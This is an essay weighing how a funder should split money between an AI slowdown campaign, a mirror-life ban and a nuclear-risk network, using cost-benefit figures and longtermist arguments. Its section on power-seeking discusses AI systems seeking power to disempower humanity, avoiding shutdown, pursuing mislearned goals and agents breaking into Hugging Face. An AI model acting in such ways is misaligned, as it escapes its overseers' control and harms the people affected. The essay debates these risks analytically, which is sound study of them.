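The claim about diminishing returns is a judgement, but it has become more plausible for AI. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world spent less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risks from AI, while private funders alone expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, so the easiest opportunities in AI may already have funding.

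Cost-benefit analysis is better at showing that a measure is worth its cost than at choosing between several that are. About 4% of the lives in the starting case would be American. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for twenty years, those lives are worth roughly $6 billion for the slowdown, $6 billion for the ban and $9 billion for the network. All three measures pass the test because these values are far above the $100 million cost.

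Only the slowdown could plausibly fail, because it might reduce incomes. If it cost the United States 1% of a $30 trillion economy in each of the three years, the expected loss would be $1.8 billion, since the campaign's funding raises the chance of a slowdown by only 0.2 percentage points. If it cost more than about 3% a year, the expected loss would exceed the benefit to Americans. The benefit to people in other countries might still justify the campaign, but an agency that counts only effects on its own citizens would reject it.

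### Does high risk make prevention less valuable?

Thorstad's main objection accepts the longtermist's ethics and questions the arithmetic. If every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, s, in each one, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − s) ÷ s

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of life, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth that fraction of one century, whatever the risk was before. Halving a 20% risk lowers the chance of extinction this century by ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, but avoiding extinction is worth only a tenth as much at the higher risk, because a world that dangerous will probably end soon anyway.

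If risk is high now, the future can be enormously valuable only if the risk later falls very low and stays there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.01% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth three centuries if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. Thorstad considers several reasons to expect risk to fall this way, including growing wisdom and greater spending on safety as societies become richer, and finds them all too weak.

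Even if Thorstad is right, the network doesn't return to first place in the example. With a constant 20% risk, if humanity survives this century, it can still expect four more. At ten billion births a century, that is 40 billion future people, well above the 9 billion that put the slowdown first. Thorstad's argument is a much stronger objection to the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than, say, reducing poverty.

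The philosopher Richard Chappell replies that the time of perils hypothesis needn't be likely. If we give the favourable case above a 1% chance and constant risk a 99% chance, the same cut in risk is worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times what it is worth under constant risk alone. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that a 1% chance is far from obvious. The hypothesis requires risk to be very high now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. We also don't give a 1% chance to every scenario with vast stakes that someone can invent, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone.

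In a comment on the same essay, Chappell responds that such scenarios are much less credible, and that the original point was only about how expected value works. If the stakes are high enough, showing that a hypothesis is probably false doesn't justify ignoring it. Chappell is right about the logic, but the probability still needs a basis. The favourable case adds as much value as the constant-risk model gives altogether if its probability is one in 1,600, but almost nothing if it is one in a million.

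*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a reason to choose a fairly high figure. A constant yearly risk of 0.1% would leave humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems too pessimistic. Humanity may face the danger from superintelligent AI once, not every year, and a benign superintelligence might remove other threats. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Thorstad's paper leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions.

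That possibility makes the safe arrival of AI more important than either of the other two aims, but it can also count against a slowdown. If AI were certain to end all other existential risks, and those risks totalled 0.2% a year, a three-year delay would add about 0.6 percentage points of risk. On the starting assumptions, the slowdown lowers the risk of extinction by only 0.36 points. (It would also prevent some existential catastrophes short of extinction, which might make up the difference.) At 0.07% a year, the figure implied by Toby Ord's estimates, the delay would add 0.2 points and still be worthwhile. Two longtermists who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about slowing it because they estimate the other risks differently.

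### Would AI seek catastrophic power?

Thorstad also doubts one of the main arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will seek it, and will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the last step doesn't follow. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

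Defenders of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal in training. One agent that was supposed to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such agents were very simple and that language models understand people much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also examines a well-known mathematical result about AI systems avoiding shutdown, and argues that avoiding shutdown is very different from trying to disempower everyone.

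The test with GPT-4o is weak evidence, because a system can describe good behaviour and then behave differently. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although models that capable can presumably explain why hacking is wrong. Thorstad could fairly answer that the break-in was nothing like an attempt to rule the world. The paper shows a gap in a leading argument, but it doesn't show that the risk is tiny. A funder whose estimate rested mainly on this argument should therefore probably lower it, but not to zero.

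Some of the risk from AI doesn't depend on this argument, because people could misuse AI or rely on it too much in a crisis. If loss of control accounts for half of the 2 points in the starting case, and a funder dismisses it completely, the estimate for the slowdown falls to about 40,000 lives, which ranks it last.

Other sceptics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as bias and loss of privacy. They argue that it increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and draws politicians' attention to the future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The paper adds that more investment could help with both present and future problems. Any distraction would count against the campaign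 for a slowdown, but someone would have to measure it before it could affect the ranking.

### Could nuclear war cause extinction?

The network's place in a longtermist ranking depends on how likely a nuclear war would be to kill everyone. The explosions alone wouldn't, so the dispute is mostly about nuclear winter.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the science at Congress's request. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found large uncertainties at every step, including how many warheads would be used, how much would burn, how high the soot would rise and how societies would cope with failed harvests. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful ones, far more than states now have.

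Scientists broadly agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put it there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that university scientists mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the danger, since severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal even if nobody struck back. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

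Even the severe forecasts usually include survivors. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average, leaving nearly 3 billion alive. An opinion piece in Common Dreams quotes science academies as warning that the worst cases could be on the scale of a mass extinction, but a mass extinction is the loss of many species, not necessarily including ours.

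Some analysts put the yearly chance of human extinction from nuclear war at less than one in a hundred billion. Critics reply that no model of something so complicated deserves that much confidence. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the real figure is one in a million, the overall estimate has to be at least one in a billion. That is a hundred times higher, but still far too low to make nuclear war a longtermist priority.

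Carl Shulman agrees that direct extinction is very unlikely and thinks Ord's figure for nuclear war is too high. But he thinks that considering only direct extinction misses most of the long-run harm. A war that destroyed much of NATO and Russia could end international cooperation, release secret stocks of biological weapons, and leave a dictatorship in control of the most powerful AI. Shulman and Thornley also note that a nuclear war could worsen the values of the societies that shape the future.

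Even a fairly small indirect harm of this kind could change the ranking. In the starting case, one of the larger nuclear catastrophes has a 2% chance of ending in extinction. If such a war also added about 4 percentage points to the chance of a later existential catastrophe, the network would match the slowdown even for a strict longtermist. Nobody has a good estimate of how much it would add. Shulman still thinks extra money usually does more good elsewhere, because highly effective ways to prevent nuclear war are scarce.

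### When should a funder split the money?

Since small changes in the assumptions reverse the order, a funder might divide the money among the campaigns. The best reason to do so is diminishing returns. A campaign for a mirror-life ban probably couldn't use $100 million well. If its first $20 million achieved everything the campaign achieves in the starting case, a foundation could give the other $80 million to the network. If the network's results grew in proportion to its funding, this split would save about 178,000 lives, 44% more than giving the network everything.

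Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to split funding. A funder who wants to maximize expected value, and whose grants don't run into diminishing returns, should give everything to the option with the highest expected value, however uncertain that estimate is. Uncertainty helps justify splitting when small grants would show which campaigns work, or when the funder has no common scale for comparing what two moral views value.

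For the second problem, Chappell sorts donations into buckets by moral principle and lets causes compete within each one. A funder with one bucket for people now alive and another for humanity's survival would spend the first on the network and the second on the slowdown. The ban would get nothing, although it does fairly well by both standards, so a funder should also look for good compromises.

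Skills and political opportunities also differ between fields. A diplomat who knows Russia's nuclear forces can't easily move to AI policy. The presidents' agreement in November to discuss nuclear risks may have created a brief opening for the network, while the AI companies' call for slower development created one for the slowdown. It would be a mistake to miss either opening because the other cause ranks slightly higher on average.

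Splitting money between options is wasteful when one is better under every plausible assumption. In the nuclear survey, based on the experts' median estimates, spending $500 million on failsafe reviews would reduce the risk 22 times as much as spending it on a fissile material treaty. Based on the superforecasters' medians, it would reduce the risk 2.5 times as much. A funder who trusts either group has no reason to fund the treaty until good opportunities for reviews run out. Splitting also fails when a campaign needs a minimum sum to achieve anything, because several half-funded campaigns may all lose. When two measures remove the same danger, as a slowdown and AI safeguards partly do for epidemics, funding both achieves less than the sum of their separate estimates.

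A single foundation doesn't need a balanced portfolio, because the balance that matters is across all funders. If others already give far more to AI safety than to nuclear risk, a foundation that thinks both deserve support may do best by giving everything to nuclear risk.

### How funders divide their money in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, puts AI first. In 2024 and 2025, it committed five to six times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity, and the split looks similar this year. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the AI and biosecurity programmes, but still names advanced AI and bioengineering as its main concerns.

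Coefficient Giving says it is moving fast because transformative AI may arrive within a few years. It cites rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. AI is also part of its reason for funding biosecurity. In a call for proposals, it warned that AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop new biological weapons.

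These are reasons to work on AI soon, not necessarily to slow it. The grants that Coefficient Giving highlights include $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for the safety laboratory Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI's research on AI progress. None of them is mainly for a slowdown. A slowdown would remove less risk if alignment research makes AI safer quickly, but it could also give researchers the time they need. So funders' decision to put AI first is only weak evidence that slowing AI should come first.

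80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, now concentrates on AI, partly for longtermist reasons. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, still raises money for nuclear policy, where it sees good projects without funding. They could both be right, since the first has to consider where people are scarce and the second where money is scarce.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

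Some of the disagreements would remain even if people agreed on every forecast, because they are about values. For example, two people might both accept the starting assumptions, but one counts only people now alive and chooses the network, while the other also counts 20 billion future people and chooses the slowdown. No experiment would settle their disagreement. The same is true of someone who thinks each death during a delay is a great loss and someone who cares only that humanity continues. Whether to act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is also partly a question of values, although the size of the chance is a question of fact.

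More evidence could settle much of the remaining disagreement. Researchers could measure more accurately how high soot rises from large fires, and run more laboratory trials to test how much AI helps novices. Nobody seems to have asked forecasters how much $100 million would raise the chance of an AI slowdown or a mirror-life ban, as the nuclear survey did for its six policies. Their answers would be uncertain, but they would replace two of the guesses that most affect the order. Researchers could later check those answers by seeing whether governments and companies had acted.

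Other questions are factual, but the answers may come too late to help funders. People will learn whether superintelligence removes other dangers only after someone builds it, and nobody alive today will see the level of risk in the year 3000. Evidence about today's models can shift opinions on whether AI would seek catastrophic power, but a sceptic can always say that the models have done nothing so extreme, and a pessimist can reply that they are not yet capable of it. A funder has to choose a probability for such questions and act on it, and someone with different values may choose the same probability and still fund a different campaign.
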